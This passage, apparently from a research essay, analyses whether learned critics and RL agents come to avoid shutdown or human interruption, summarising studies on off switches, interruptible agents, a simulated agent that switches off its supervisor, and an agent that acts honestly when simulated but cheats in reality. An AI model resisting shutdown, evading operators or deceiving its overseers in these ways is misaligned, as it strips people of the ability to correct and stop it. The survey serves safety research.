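Freire and colleagues turned the three-state example into two tests. In both, the agent can move between two states for up to ten steps or leave for an end state. Every step has a true reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+, so it is best to keep moving until time runs out, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it is best to leave as soon as possible. The agent has to learn the best choice from an expert's demonstrations. A method with a built-in preference for long or short episodes will do well on one test and badly on the other.

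In tests of three public implementations of GAIL, each run from 15 random starting points, two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−. The third did the opposite. All three implement the same published algorithm, so an engineer who swapped one library for another could turn a survival bias into a termination bias without changing the demonstrations or the task.

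A program that learned its reward from comparisons between clips of behaviour matched the expert in some runs and did no better than random in others. Freire and colleagues traced this to the program's use of clips of equal length, with no allowance for episodes that ended early. Every clip in these tests had the same total reward, so the comparisons contained no information, and the reward model kept its random initial values throughout training. Those values determined whether the agent preferred to continue. This is a practical example of the constant that preferences leave undetermined in a learned reward.

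A critic like the one LeCun proposes could acquire the same biases if it learned one of its submodules from demonstrations. The experiments don't test how strong those biases would be if a planner added a hardwired cost to the learned cost.

### Pessimism and the lava grid

In the offline experiments, some agents kept going even when their rewards gave them no reason to. An offline agent can't correct its value estimates by acting, so if it overestimates the value of an action missing from its data, it may choose that action. Many offline algorithms therefore use pessimism, a training rule that assigns low value to actions and states poorly covered by the data.

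In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that pessimism can make an agent behave well even if its rewards are wrong. They replaced the reward of every recorded step with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. By "survival instinct" they mean a tendency to keep doing, over the long run, things that appear in the recorded data. For a hopper this often means not falling, but it doesn't mean resisting a person who wants to switch the agent off.

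A grid containing a key and some lava illustrates the effect. The true reward is +1 for touching the key and −1 for touching lava. Some recorded runs ended when they touched lava, and others wandered until time ran out. Runs that reached the key could stay there forever. Longer runs therefore tended to end closer to the key.

The agent's algorithm lowers the value of each action by an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the data. An action recorded once has ten times the penalty of an action recorded 100 times. Where a run stops early, the algorithm assigns the lowest possible value to the missing remainder. Even if every recorded reward is zero, the route to the key therefore has a higher value than the route into the lava, because the data stop at the lava but continue along the route to the key. The agent reaches the key, and it learns the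 same route with the random and the negated rewards. Behavioural cloning fails on the same recordings because it also copies the moves that led to bad endings.

The agent needs both pessimism and recordings in which longer runs are better. With zero rewards and no pessimism, it would have no reason to prefer one route to another. Pessimism keeps the agent close to whatever the recordings contain, so if the longest runs had circled uselessly in a corner, it could have learned to circle there.

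Pessimism can reverse the effect of missing data from after a robot's shutdown. In the earlier example of 100 robots at 5% charge, the critic predicted too low a cost because the stranded half recorded nothing. A pessimistic critic that learns step by step would instead assign a high cost to the point where the stranded robots' data stop. This would make the robot avoid an empty battery, and perhaps any state in which it is off. LeCun's squared-error recipe contains no pessimism, so this effect would arise only if designers added pessimism to it.

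### The theorem

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately solves the following problem. Let r be the reward recorded in the data, right or wrong, and let c be 1 for any combination of state and action that never appears in the data and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses its behaviour so as to

maximise the expected sum of γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

while keeping the expected sum of γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) at zero

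The agent's tendency to stay within the recorded data comes from pessimism, without anyone programming it in. A pessimistic algorithm has to do well under every reward function that agrees with the recorded rewards, including functions with a huge penalty for everything outside the data, so the only safe response is to stay within the data. This takes foresight, because an action that is in the data may still lead to a state the data doesn't cover.

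The main theorem adds the condition that the data are positively biased, meaning that every agent that stays within the data and does well by the recorded reward also does nearly as well as possible by the true reward. If the data also cover the best behaviour, the pessimistic agent does nearly as well as possible by the true reward and rarely leaves the data. Both guarantees become tighter with more data and more pessimism. An offline agent can therefore succeed with either a correct reward or favourable data.

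If the recordings cover only safe states, the theorem predicts safe behaviour without an explicit safety rule. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated driving and pushing tasks by deleting every unsafe step before training. ATAC, one of the most pessimistic algorithms in the study, stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks. On the four circling tasks, it exceeded the limit by a factor of about three to six. The proofs also cover some algorithms that plan with a learned world model, which are the closest to LeCun's design, but Li and colleagues did not test them.

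### What happened to the hopper

The study trained 16,284 agents, including those used to choose settings and those trained on the true rewards. The locomotion tests used three simulated robots, with five sets of recordings for each. A score of 0 is roughly the level of random actions and 100 that of an expert. The table shows ATAC's results on the hopper, with the average number of steps per episode in brackets. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

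| | Recordings of random actions | Recordings of a mediocre agent | Recordings of many agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | 1 (22) | 44 (457) | 15 (197) |
| True reward | 6 (79) | 85 (808) | 102 (1,000) |
| True reward, falls deleted | 19 (567) | 88 (840) | 99 (1,000) |
| Zero reward | 23 (714) | 94 (1,000) | 66 (905) |
| Random reward | 18 (553) | 92 (999) | 77 (909) |
| Negated reward | 31 (959) | 92 (998) | 48 (910) |

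The effect is clearest in the middle column. The recorded hopper fell after 457 steps on average, yet agents trained on its recordings with any of the wrong rewards stayed up for almost the full episode. They also scored higher than the agent trained on the true reward. The negated reward penalised the hopper for staying up and for moving forward, which should have made an early fall attractive. But under its settings, ATAC could rate unfamiliar states at least twice as bad as receiving the worst recorded reward forever, so it could still rate leaving the data as worse than staying upright.

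The wrong-reward agents also had the advantage of training on data from which Li and colleagues had deleted the recorded falls. Otherwise each fall would have acted as an end state within the data, and an agent could have stayed within the data forever by falling over. To test the effect of this change, they deleted the falls while keeping the true reward, and concluded that ATAC's results were similar with and without the falls. That holds for the middle and right columns, but in the left column deleting the falls increased the average episode from 79 steps to 567. Setting the reward to zero as well raised it to 714, a further increase within the margin of error, so on this dataset deleting the falls affected episode length more than changing the reward did.

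A second set of tests shows how the same tendency can favour ending an episode. Fifteen tasks asked a simulated robot arm to do things such as reaching for a target or inserting a peg. The programmers marked each successful run as ending in a state that lasts for ever, while failed runs stopped after 500 steps. Staying within the data for ever then meant finishing the task. With the negated reward, dawdling paid more than finishing, yet ATAC succeeded in 81% of attempts at the reaching task, against 86% with the true reward and 59% for behavioural cloning. (ATAC did worse than behavioural cloning on some tasks, such as opening a drawer, even with the true reward.)

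Whether a pessimistic critic favours staying switched on can depend on how its training data treat shutdowns. If a robot's recordings include shutdowns labelled as end states, being off lies within the data, so pessimism gives the robot no special reason to avoid it. If the designers discard those records, being off lies outside the data, so the critic assigns it a low value. Changing the reward might not help in that case, since the hopper stayed upright even with the sign of its reward reversed.

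Li and colleagues never gave the agents the true reward, but they used it to choose the degree of pessimism. For each dataset and each wrong reward, they tried up to four settings and reported results from the one with the best true score. Someone without a correct reward could not choose settings this way and might do worse. The selection was also noisy. PSPI, another strongly pessimistic algorithm, averaged 925 steps in one case while the researchers were choosing its settings, but only 546 in the final test.

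Other algorithms gave mixed results. Conservative Q-learning, a popular algorithm, scored 81 on recordings of a mediocre two-legged walker with the true reward and only 2 with a zero reward. It also scored 2 with the true reward when the falls were deleted from the recordings, so the wrong reward may not explain the low score. The Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a desired total reward, scored between 62 and 64 on the mediocre hopper recordings whatever the reward. It doesn't use pessimism, and Li and colleagues suggest that the reward labels don't affect it because it doesn't explicitly maximise reward.

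### Where the effect fails

Episodes of the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, always last 1,000 steps however badly it runs, so a recording's length is unrelated to its quality. One dataset mixes expert and mediocre runs, and an agent can stay within the data to the end of an episode by following either kind. On this dataset, ATAC scored 92 with the true reward but 46, 45 and 41 with the zero, random and negated rewards, while behavioural cloning scored 68. With the wrong rewards, the agent still stayed within the data but had no reason to favour the better runs.

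On recordings of experts only, ATAC scored between 92 and 94 with every reward. An agent that stays within such data will largely act like an expert. Shin, Dragan and Brown had already suspected that offline agents that did well with zero or random rewards were in effect imitating experts.

The right-hand column of the hopper table gives results for more varied recordings, which come from many versions of an agent at different stages of training and contain several ways of staying up. With every wrong reward, PSPI kept the hopper upright for almost 1,000 steps but scored only between 31 and 47, against 101 with the true reward. A hopper would score about 31 for standing still. The agent learned to survive without learning the task. Researchers usually want varied data because they may include better behaviour, but such data also offer more ways to survive without doing anything useful.

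Li and colleagues propose a number for how much the recordings alone contribute. They train agents on the zero, random and negated rewards, measure each agent's true score and take the lowest of the three. If J* is the estimated best possible score and J is that lowest score, then

estimated data bias = J* / (J* − J)

The value is 1 if the worst agent scores zero and infinite if it matches or beats J*. With J* set to 100, ATAC's scores give about 11.8 for the mediocre hopper recordings, 1.9 for the varied ones and infinity for the expert ones. The mixed half-cheetah recordings give about 1.7. The value depends on the algorithm as well as the data, and computing it requires knowing the true reward.

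Data bias also measures success at the task, which can differ from survival. Recordings of a hopper taking random actions have a data bias of only about 1.2, close to the minimum. Yet agents trained on those recordings with wrong rewards stayed up for 553 to 959 steps on average, while the recorded hopper fell after 22. To detect a preference for continuing, a researcher would have to compare how long the agents run as well as how well they score.

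## Does a critic learn to avoid being interrupted by people?

An interruption is when a person or safety mechanism overrides or stops the agent while it runs. The agent can usually continue afterwards, unlike at the end of an episode, so it keeps collecting data and can learn where people tend to intervene. A preference about interruptions also matters more than one about episode endings, because a robot that avoids its operator prevents her from correcting it, while a hopper that stays upright for no reason just wastes time. Most of the research again uses rewards instead of costs.

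### The robot that works in the rain

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for fetching a box from 1 to 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting. The robot therefore has a reason to stay indoors, although its designers chose the rewards so that it would go out.

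The operator only wanted to protect the robot from the rain, but its training data recorded her interventions as if they were part of the yard, like a locked gate. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs is likely to introduce a bias too, as the missing records did in the example of 100 robots at 5% charge.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. The operator's signal replaces the action the robot would have chosen with another, such as stopping. The robot learns from the stop as if it had decided to stop, so it still finds out what stopping leads to. Whether being stopped outside lowers its estimate of the value of going there depends on its learning rule.

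### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of values. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted future reward of taking action a in state s, so the table is a kind of critic. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. It then moves the entry for (s, a) part of the way towards a new target. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far:

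Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ × the highest Q(s′, ·) of any action]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

In the Sarsa formula, a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, even if an operator imposed it. Q-learning uses the best available action whatever the agent does next. (With costs, the lowest value would replace the highest.)

A two-state example from one of Orseau and Armstrong's proofs shows the difference. Call the states indoors and outdoors. Indoors, the agent can earn 0.9 by staying or 1 by going out. Outdoors, it earns 1 for working, but an operator may force it to stop, which earns 0. The discount factor is 0.5. Without interruptions, going out and working is worth 2, staying indoors for one more step is worth 1.9, and stopping for one step while outdoors is worth 1.

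Suppose the table already contains these values and α is 0.5. The agent goes out, and the operator immediately stops it. The entry for going out changes as follows:

| | Value used for the next action | Target | New value of going out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 (working) | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Sarsa | 1 (stopping) | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 1.75 |

After one interruption, the Sarsa agent rates going out below staying in, while the Q-learning agent's preference hasn't changed. If the operator stops the agent at least half the time, going out is worth at most 1.75 under Sarsa, and staying indoors forever is worth 1.8. The Sarsa agent's estimate is accurate, because going out does earn less when the operator keeps stopping it. The Q-learning agent doesn't learn to avoid the operator because it overestimates the reward it will get.

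Sarsa needs only a small change to behave like Q-learning here. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe-Sarsa uses the same formula, but draws a′ from the agent's own policy (its rule for choosing actions) instead of using the action the operator imposed. In the example, the agent would have chosen to work, so the target is 2 again.

### What the theorem requires

Orseau and Armstrong prove that the values learned by Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa converge to those of the task without interruptions. The proof requires bounded rewards and a finite number of states and actions, with every state reachable from every other. The learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The agent must come to choose the action it rates best, yet still try every action in every state infinitely often.

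The last requirement conflicts with reliable interruption. If operators always stopped the agent at the same place, it would never learn what happens beyond that point. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some commands, with a probability that shrinks over time. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the agent obeys a command at step t with probability 1 − 1/log t. After a million steps, it would still ignore about 7% of commands. Replacing the numerator in 1/log t with a smaller constant would lower this share. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether obedience could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

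*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, describes the guarantee as "algorithm-specific and asymptotic". The guarantee covers what the agent will prefer after unlimited experience, but doesn't limit how strongly the agent avoids operators before then. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume a table with a separate entry for each state and action, so they don't automatically apply to a neural network, which shares its parameters across states.

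### What LeCun's critic would learn

LeCun's simple recipe trains the critic to predict a later cost, which reflects whatever happened to the robot in the meantime, including any override. In this respect the recipe resembles Sarsa. Suppose a robot outdoors has a later cost of 0.2 if nobody disturbs it and 0.8 if an operator stops it, and operators stop it half the time. The critic learns to predict 0.5. If it predicts 0.4 for indoors, the planner will favour staying indoors, as in the rain example.

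The critic can also learn to favour interruptions. If operators usually carry a stopped robot to a charger, interruptions may precede low costs, and the critic will then predict lower costs in places where people interrupt. Orseau and Armstrong count this as a failure too, because they want an agent that neither avoids nor seeks interruptions.

What happens after an interruption therefore matters. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated drones flying through traffic under the control of a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. While a supervisor steered, the network kept updating its memory with observations from manoeuvres it hadn't chosen, and collisions became more likely after it regained control. The researchers then designed networks that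 take account of interruptions, and the best had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard network.

Conrad and colleagues did not test whether the drones learned to avoid their supervisors. But a critic trained on the costs recorded after such overrides would correctly associate interruptions with collisions. Making it safer to hand back control might therefore also weaken the critic's preference against interruptions.

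### The off-switch experiment

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested whether agents learn to disable an off switch. An agent in a small grid has to walk through a narrow corridor to reach a goal. It gets a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. One tile in the corridor has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent, which then stays there, still losing 1 per step, until the episode ends at step 100. A button away from the direct path disables the interruption.

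*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reused the grid, reports that the direct path takes 8 steps and returns 42 if nothing interrupts the agent, while the detour over the button takes 12 steps and returns 38. An interrupted episode returns −100. The direct path therefore returns −29 on average, so an agent that maximised its average reward would press the button. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that would not press it, and they judged safety by the reward in uninterrupted episodes only.

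The researchers trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which learns the value of its own current behaviour, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning to neural networks, ignored it. The results are averages over the best 15 of 20 runs.

Rainbow's indifference to interruption depended on which action it learned from. During an interruption, the environment replaced the agent's "left" with "up", and Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow learned from "up", the action carried out. If it had learned from "left", its data would have shown that moving left in the corridor sometimes leaves the agent stuck, and the interruption would have become part of the task again.

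*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) repeated the test with four algorithms. Agents trained with Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa (which the paper calls Virtual Sarsa) left the switch alone, although some Safe-Sarsa runs fluctuated between strategies. Agents trained with ordinary Sarsa disabled it, as did those trained with an evolution strategy, which tries out variants of the agent's whole behaviour and keeps those with a higher total reward.

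Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the behaviour it is currently following. Safe-Sarsa does this but leaves the switch alone, so that can't be the explanation. Langlois and Everitt argue that the difference depends on whether the overrides affect the values an algorithm converges to.

An algorithm that ignores an operator's overrides may also ignore harmful interference with its actions. In another grid, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions were random. Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa ignored both overrides and the whisky's effect, so they drank it, while ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy took account of both and avoided the whisky. Designers can get the desired behaviour in both cases by treating the operator's override as a changed action and the effect of the whisky as a fact about the environment.

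In a third test, the agent could deceive its supervisor. It could earn a reward of 2 by doing a real task honestly, or 3 by exploiting a flaw. The supervisor first simulated the agent's behaviour. If the agent cheated in the simulation, the supervisor forced it to abort the real task, which gave a reward of −3. In all 100 runs, the evolution strategy produced an agent that was honest in the simulation and cheated in reality. The Q-learning agent cheated in both and was caught every time. Langlois and Everitt prefer Q-learning in this case, even though it earned less, because the supervisor can see what is wrong.

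### Learning from interventions

Some researchers deliberately train robots to avoid interventions. If a person takes over whenever a robot drives badly, the robot can learn from avoiding takeovers, and nobody has to write a reward for good driving. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) rewarded a real car for the distance it travelled before its safety driver took control. Starting from random parameters and using a single camera, the car learned to follow a lane in a handful of training episodes.

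Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*, built a pavement robot that is closer to LeCun's design because it plans with a learned cost. A person walked behind it with a remote control and took over when it hit an obstacle or was about to leave the pavement. The training data covered 17.4 km and contained 1,926 such takeovers, roughly one every 9 metres. From a camera image and a proposed sequence of actions, a neural network predicted the probability d that the person would be in control at each future step. The planner chose the sequence with the lowest total of

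d + α × (distance between the action and the desired heading)²

Here α is the weight on following directions, such as turning left at a junction. The test routes had no junctions, so the researchers set α to zero, which left the predicted takeovers as the entire cost.

The network also needed data for the steps after a takeover, so Kahn and colleagues filled these in with random actions and marked the robot as still under human control. The network thus learned to predict a higher total for an early takeover than for a late one, regardless of what the robot does afterwards. This gives human control an explicit cost, like the learned values for end states discussed earlier, but the cost always counts against the robot, even when a takeover prevents an accident.

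The robot navigated better than robots trained by behavioural cloning or by Kendall's method. Its only actions were changes of heading, and it lowered its predicted cost by driving well. A planner with more options might lower that cost by blocking the remote control's signal or driving out of the person's sight. This is inferred from what the cost permits, and neither Kahn's nor Kendall's robot was seen doing it.

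Simulated agents have also learned to avoid interventions by staying out of situations that trigger them. In *RLIF* (2023), by Luo and colleagues, an agent's entire reward comes from an expert's decisions about when to intervene. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, applied this method to a simulated lunar lander, with a program that intervened if the lander descended too fast near the ground. The lander learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground instead of landing.

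If a supervisor steps in only before a crash, rather than at every departure from the best behaviour, many useless behaviours also avoid all interventions. Pronovost and colleagues therefore add a penalty for departing from an earlier policy that already contains some knowledge of the task. With this change the lander learned to land. The penalty didn't help when the earlier policy had learned only from interventions, even though that policy succeeded almost half the time. All these experiments used programs as the expert, so they don't show how agents would respond to a human supervisor.

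Langlois and Everitt cite a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a filter trained to block dangerous actions. A trained filter is easier to fool in this way than a person with a power switch, but designers may well rely on a filter when they can't have a person watch every step.

### A planner that foresees an interruption

Orseau and Armstrong's theorem shows how to remove the bias that past interruptions leave in an agent's values. A planner with an unbiased critic could still avoid an operator, because its world model may predict what the operator is about to do.

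Suppose the critic predicts the same future cost everywhere, so it can't affect the choice between two routes. The warehouse robot can take the main aisle at a hardwired cost of 1 per step or a back corridor at 2 per step. Over three steps, the main aisle costs 3 and the corridor 6. Then a technician appears in the main aisle, and the world model predicts she will stop the robot after its first step. If a stopped robot costs 4 per step, the main aisle now costs 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, so the planner chooses the corridor.

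Whether the world model predicts the stop depends partly on how the memory records earlier ones. If the memory pairs the robot's intended action, "drive on", with the stop that followed, the world model learns that driving near technicians leads to stopping. If it records "stop" as the action, the world model can still predict that driving on will succeed, and the planner will choose the main aisle. The same recording choice decided Rainbow's behaviour in the gridworld. Recording "stop" works only for overrides that replace the robot's action. When a technician lifts the robot off the floor, there is no substitute action to record, and an accurate world model will represent her like any other moving obstacle.

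Orseau and Armstrong extend their result to an ideal planner, which no computer could run and which learns any deterministic computable environment. But the proof keeps interruptions out of the environment that the planner models, so the planner never predicts one. They leave open the case of interruptions that an agent can predict, such as one every night at 2 a.m. The agent should then finish or secure its work beforehand without resisting the interruption, and they think this may need a completely different solution.

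*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) simulates an agent, the "child", that learns to look after a supervisor, the "mother", who can interrupt it. The child can use one step to switch her off permanently, after which it collects its own reward without interruption. In the training world, leaving her on earns the child more only if the reward for care is at least about 0.82 times its own reward. When their own reward was high, children often switched off mothers who merely stopped them, and this happened in all five runs of each such condition. Children almost never switched off mothers who corrected them. In this very simple world, whether a child switched its mother off depended partly on how she interrupted it.

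*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a more general limit for agents that maximise a single discounted reward. It takes five requirements from earlier work on corrigibility (accepting correction), including shutting down on command and neither preventing nor causing that command. It shows that no single reward function can satisfy all five in every environment of a certain broad class. The theorem does not rule out a reward function that satisfies them in one particular warehouse.

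An agent that is unsure what people want may have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the Off-Switch Game model, the agent treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that carrying on would be bad. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports later work which found that even an agent with the right goal may resist shutdown if it has information that the person lacks. LeCun's basic critic outputs one predicted cost with no measure of uncertainty about what people want, so it doesn't meet the Off-Switch Game's condition.

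Engineers can also limit what the planner can do about an interruption. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as people's ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. It recommends placing those mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. In the gridworld, this would mean removing the button. The warehouse robot's planner could still choose the back corridor, because avoiding a technician doesn't require tampering with anything.

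## Is a critic that favours survival mistaken, or is it predicting correctly?

A critic that favours survival is right if shutdown would raise the hardwired cost by as much as the critic predicts, and it has misgeneralised if shutdown would leave the cost unchanged or lower it. If shutdown would raise the cost, but by less than the critic predicts, the planner puts more effort into avoiding shutdown than the hardwired cost justifies.

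### Two critics that agree throughout training

Suppose that in training, warehouse robots that keep running reach their chargers and have low costs. A few robots shut down in the aisles, where they block the others, and a camera records the high costs that follow. No robot shuts down at a charger during training. Later the warehouse introduces a nightly shutdown, in which a technician switches off each robot at its charger. There are no parcels at night, so a robot at its charger has zero cost whether it is on or off. The table gives the actual future cost of each state and the predictions of two critics.

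| State | Actual future cost | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, on the way to the charger (training) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Running at the charger (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Off in an aisle (training) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Off at the charger (new) | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Critic A has learned to predict a high cost when a robot stops in an aisle, and critic B has learned to predict a high cost when a robot stops anywhere. Both fit the training data perfectly, so the designers can't tell from the training error which one they have.

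At night, critic A predicts the same cost whether the robot is running or off. Driving away would use energy, so the planner leaves the robot where it is. With critic B, the predicted cost of waiting is 10. (For simplicity, the planner adds the critic's output only for the last state of each plan.) A five-step drive around the warehouse and back to the charger, at 1 per step, has a predicted total of 5, so the robot drives off. It incurs a cost of 5 to avoid being off, which would have had a cost of 0.

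Designers can therefore distinguish the two forms by recording the hardwired cost for robots that escape and for comparable robots that don't. Langosco and colleagues use a similar criterion to separate misgeneralisation from a badly written reward. A misgeneralising agent scores poorly on the reward that trained it, while an agent that exploits a badly written reward scores well on it. Designers can also compare the critic's outputs for two states that differ only in whether the robot is on, but they need the actual costs to judge whether a difference is an error.

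A critic is accurate here if it correctly predicts the hardwired cost as the designers wrote it. If the formula treats a switched-off robot's battery as empty and assigns a high cost, a critic that favours survival for this reason is predicting correctly. More training would only reinforce that prediction, so the designers would have to correct the formula to change it.

### Survival as a correct forecast

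Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, shows that the first form requires little. If the hardwired cost rises as the battery runs down, and the agent predicts that people might not want to recharge it, then plans that give the agent control over its own charging have a lower predicted cost. Byrnes makes the same argument about LeCun's terms for pain and curiosity. He doubts that removing these terms would help much, because a useful aim such as designing a better solar cell also gives an agent a reason to stay on.

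Every prediction in this argument can be correct. But the critic's preference for survival depends on facts that people can change, such as whether a second robot can take over the deliveries. If one can, an accurate critic that receives this information stops favouring survival, but a misgeneralising critic may not.

Because of this insensitivity, survival resembles a final goal in the second form. Critic B's output contains no information about what survival was useful for. The planner adds that output to the total and looks for a plan that lowers the total, as it would with a handwritten term for staying switched on. LeCun's planner adds the critic's output at every simulated step, so this preference can count several times within one plan.

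*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a similar arrangement as one agent inside another. The inner agent acts on its learned desires. The larger system also has a process that keeps adjusting those desires to match the reward, so that the larger system maximises reward. By this description, survival is a final goal for the planner between updates of the critic, but an error for the system that includes the training. How long it remains a goal depends on how quickly training corrects the error.

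### What a critic learned in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues observed a critic that had misgeneralised, though not about survival. In CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels, an agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and there is no other reward. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where the coin was placed at random.

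The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so they did not ignore it completely. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often. A small amount of varied data can therefore greatly improve what an agent learns, but it doesn't always. In another game, a mouse learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. It kept heading for the corner even when the researchers trained it with cheese scattered around that area, unless the area was quite large.

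The critic was tested separately on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. It predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. This is a prediction error, because reaching the end earns nothing when the coin is elsewhere.

The policy, the network that chose the actions, had learned something different from the critic. The researchers tested this by making the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, so an agent that followed its critic would have stopped there. Instead, the agent went through the wall in all 114 cases in which it reached it. Langosco and colleagues call the policy's goal "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They point out that a policy could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right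 values.

LeCun's planner uses the critic directly, so its behaviour should follow the critic's errors more closely than the CoinRun policy's did. In his fast mode, a second network imitates the planner, and its behaviour could diverge from the critic's predictions, as the CoinRun policy's did. Correcting the critic would then not be enough, because the second network would still need retraining.

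Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that occur more often. Whether a robot is on or off is a very simple feature, but a critic can learn to use it only if the training data include both states. If all the data come from running robots, a high battery reading or a long distance to the nearest technician is a more likely proxy. The CoinRun experiment shows that a critic can misgeneralise in this way, but not how often one would do so about survival, because the agents had no planner and nobody tried to switch them off.

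### How many of the goals that fit the data avoid shutdown?

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, approach this question by counting possible goals. They represent the goal an agent learns in training as a reward for every possible state. The training-compatible goal set contains every assignment of rewards for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. In CoinRun, the set includes rewarding the coin and rewarding the end of the level.

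The agent then enters a new state, where it can shut down or do something else. None of the states it can now reach appeared in training, so their rewards can take any values without affecting how well the goal fits the data. Shutting down leads to an end state, whose reward the agent collects once. The agent can return to some of the other states repeatedly, and the discount factor is high enough for the repeat visits to count.

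The proof takes any goal for which shutting down is best, so the end state must have a higher reward than each of the n states that the agent can revisit. Swapping the end state's reward with that of one of these states gives a new goal that fits the training data equally well. Shutting down is no longer best under the new goal, because the agent can collect the high reward repeatedly by staying on. Each of the n possible swaps produces a different goal, so for every goal that favours shutdown, at least n others favour avoiding it. Goals that favour avoiding shutdown therefore make up at least n/(n + 1) of the total.

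Suppose a robot can shut down or park for good in one of three places, with a discount factor of 0.9. A parking place is worth ten times its reward, while the end state gives its reward only once. There are 24 ways to distribute the rewards 6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 over the four states. Shutting down is best only if the end state has the reward of 6, since the best parking place is then worth 5. This happens in 6 cases. In the other 18, some parking place is worth 60, so the robot stays on. That is 3/4 of the cases, as the formula gives for n = 3.

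The result depends on rewards that are never negative. With rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the robot avoids shutdown in all 24 cases, because every arrangement offers a parking place worth at least 30. Subtracting 5 from each reward gives −4, −3, −2 and −1. Parking is then worth −10 at best and shutting down −4 at worst, so the robot shuts down in all 24 cases. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a hardwired cost that only counts harms, since its rewards would never be positive.

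Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that no training state is reachable from the new one. The last assumption fits the warehouse badly, because a robot that rolls away from a technician goes back to the aisles and chargers it knew in training.

The most doubtful assumption is that training chooses at random among the goals that fit the data. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Colour and shape had fitted the training data equally well, but the agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time. Networks favour some compatible goals over others, and we can't tell which by counting them.

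We can do the same kind of count for a critic. If a planner compares n + 1 unfamiliar final states, one of which is being off, and every ordering of the critic's outputs is equally likely, then being off has the lowest predicted cost in only one case out of n + 1, whatever the discount factor or the sign of the costs. But this share depends on how finely we divide up the states. If we count off in an aisle, off at a charger and off in a storage room as three states, shutdown has the lowest predicted cost more often, although nothing about the robot has changed.

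Krakovna and Kramar build on a theorem from Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). An earlier result showed that in fully observable environments, most reward functions make staying alive part of the best behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli extend this to agents that don't behave optimally, as long as changing their goals can readily redirect them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in such claims but questions how useful they are for prediction. In many situations, an agent's options can't be ranked by any relevant notion of power, so knowing that it tends to seek power doesn't help predict which option it will take. It argues that these results are probably more informative about agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. A warehouse robot at its charger is far from that situation,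 and the costs in its training data are a better guide to its behaviour.

### Does further training correct the error?

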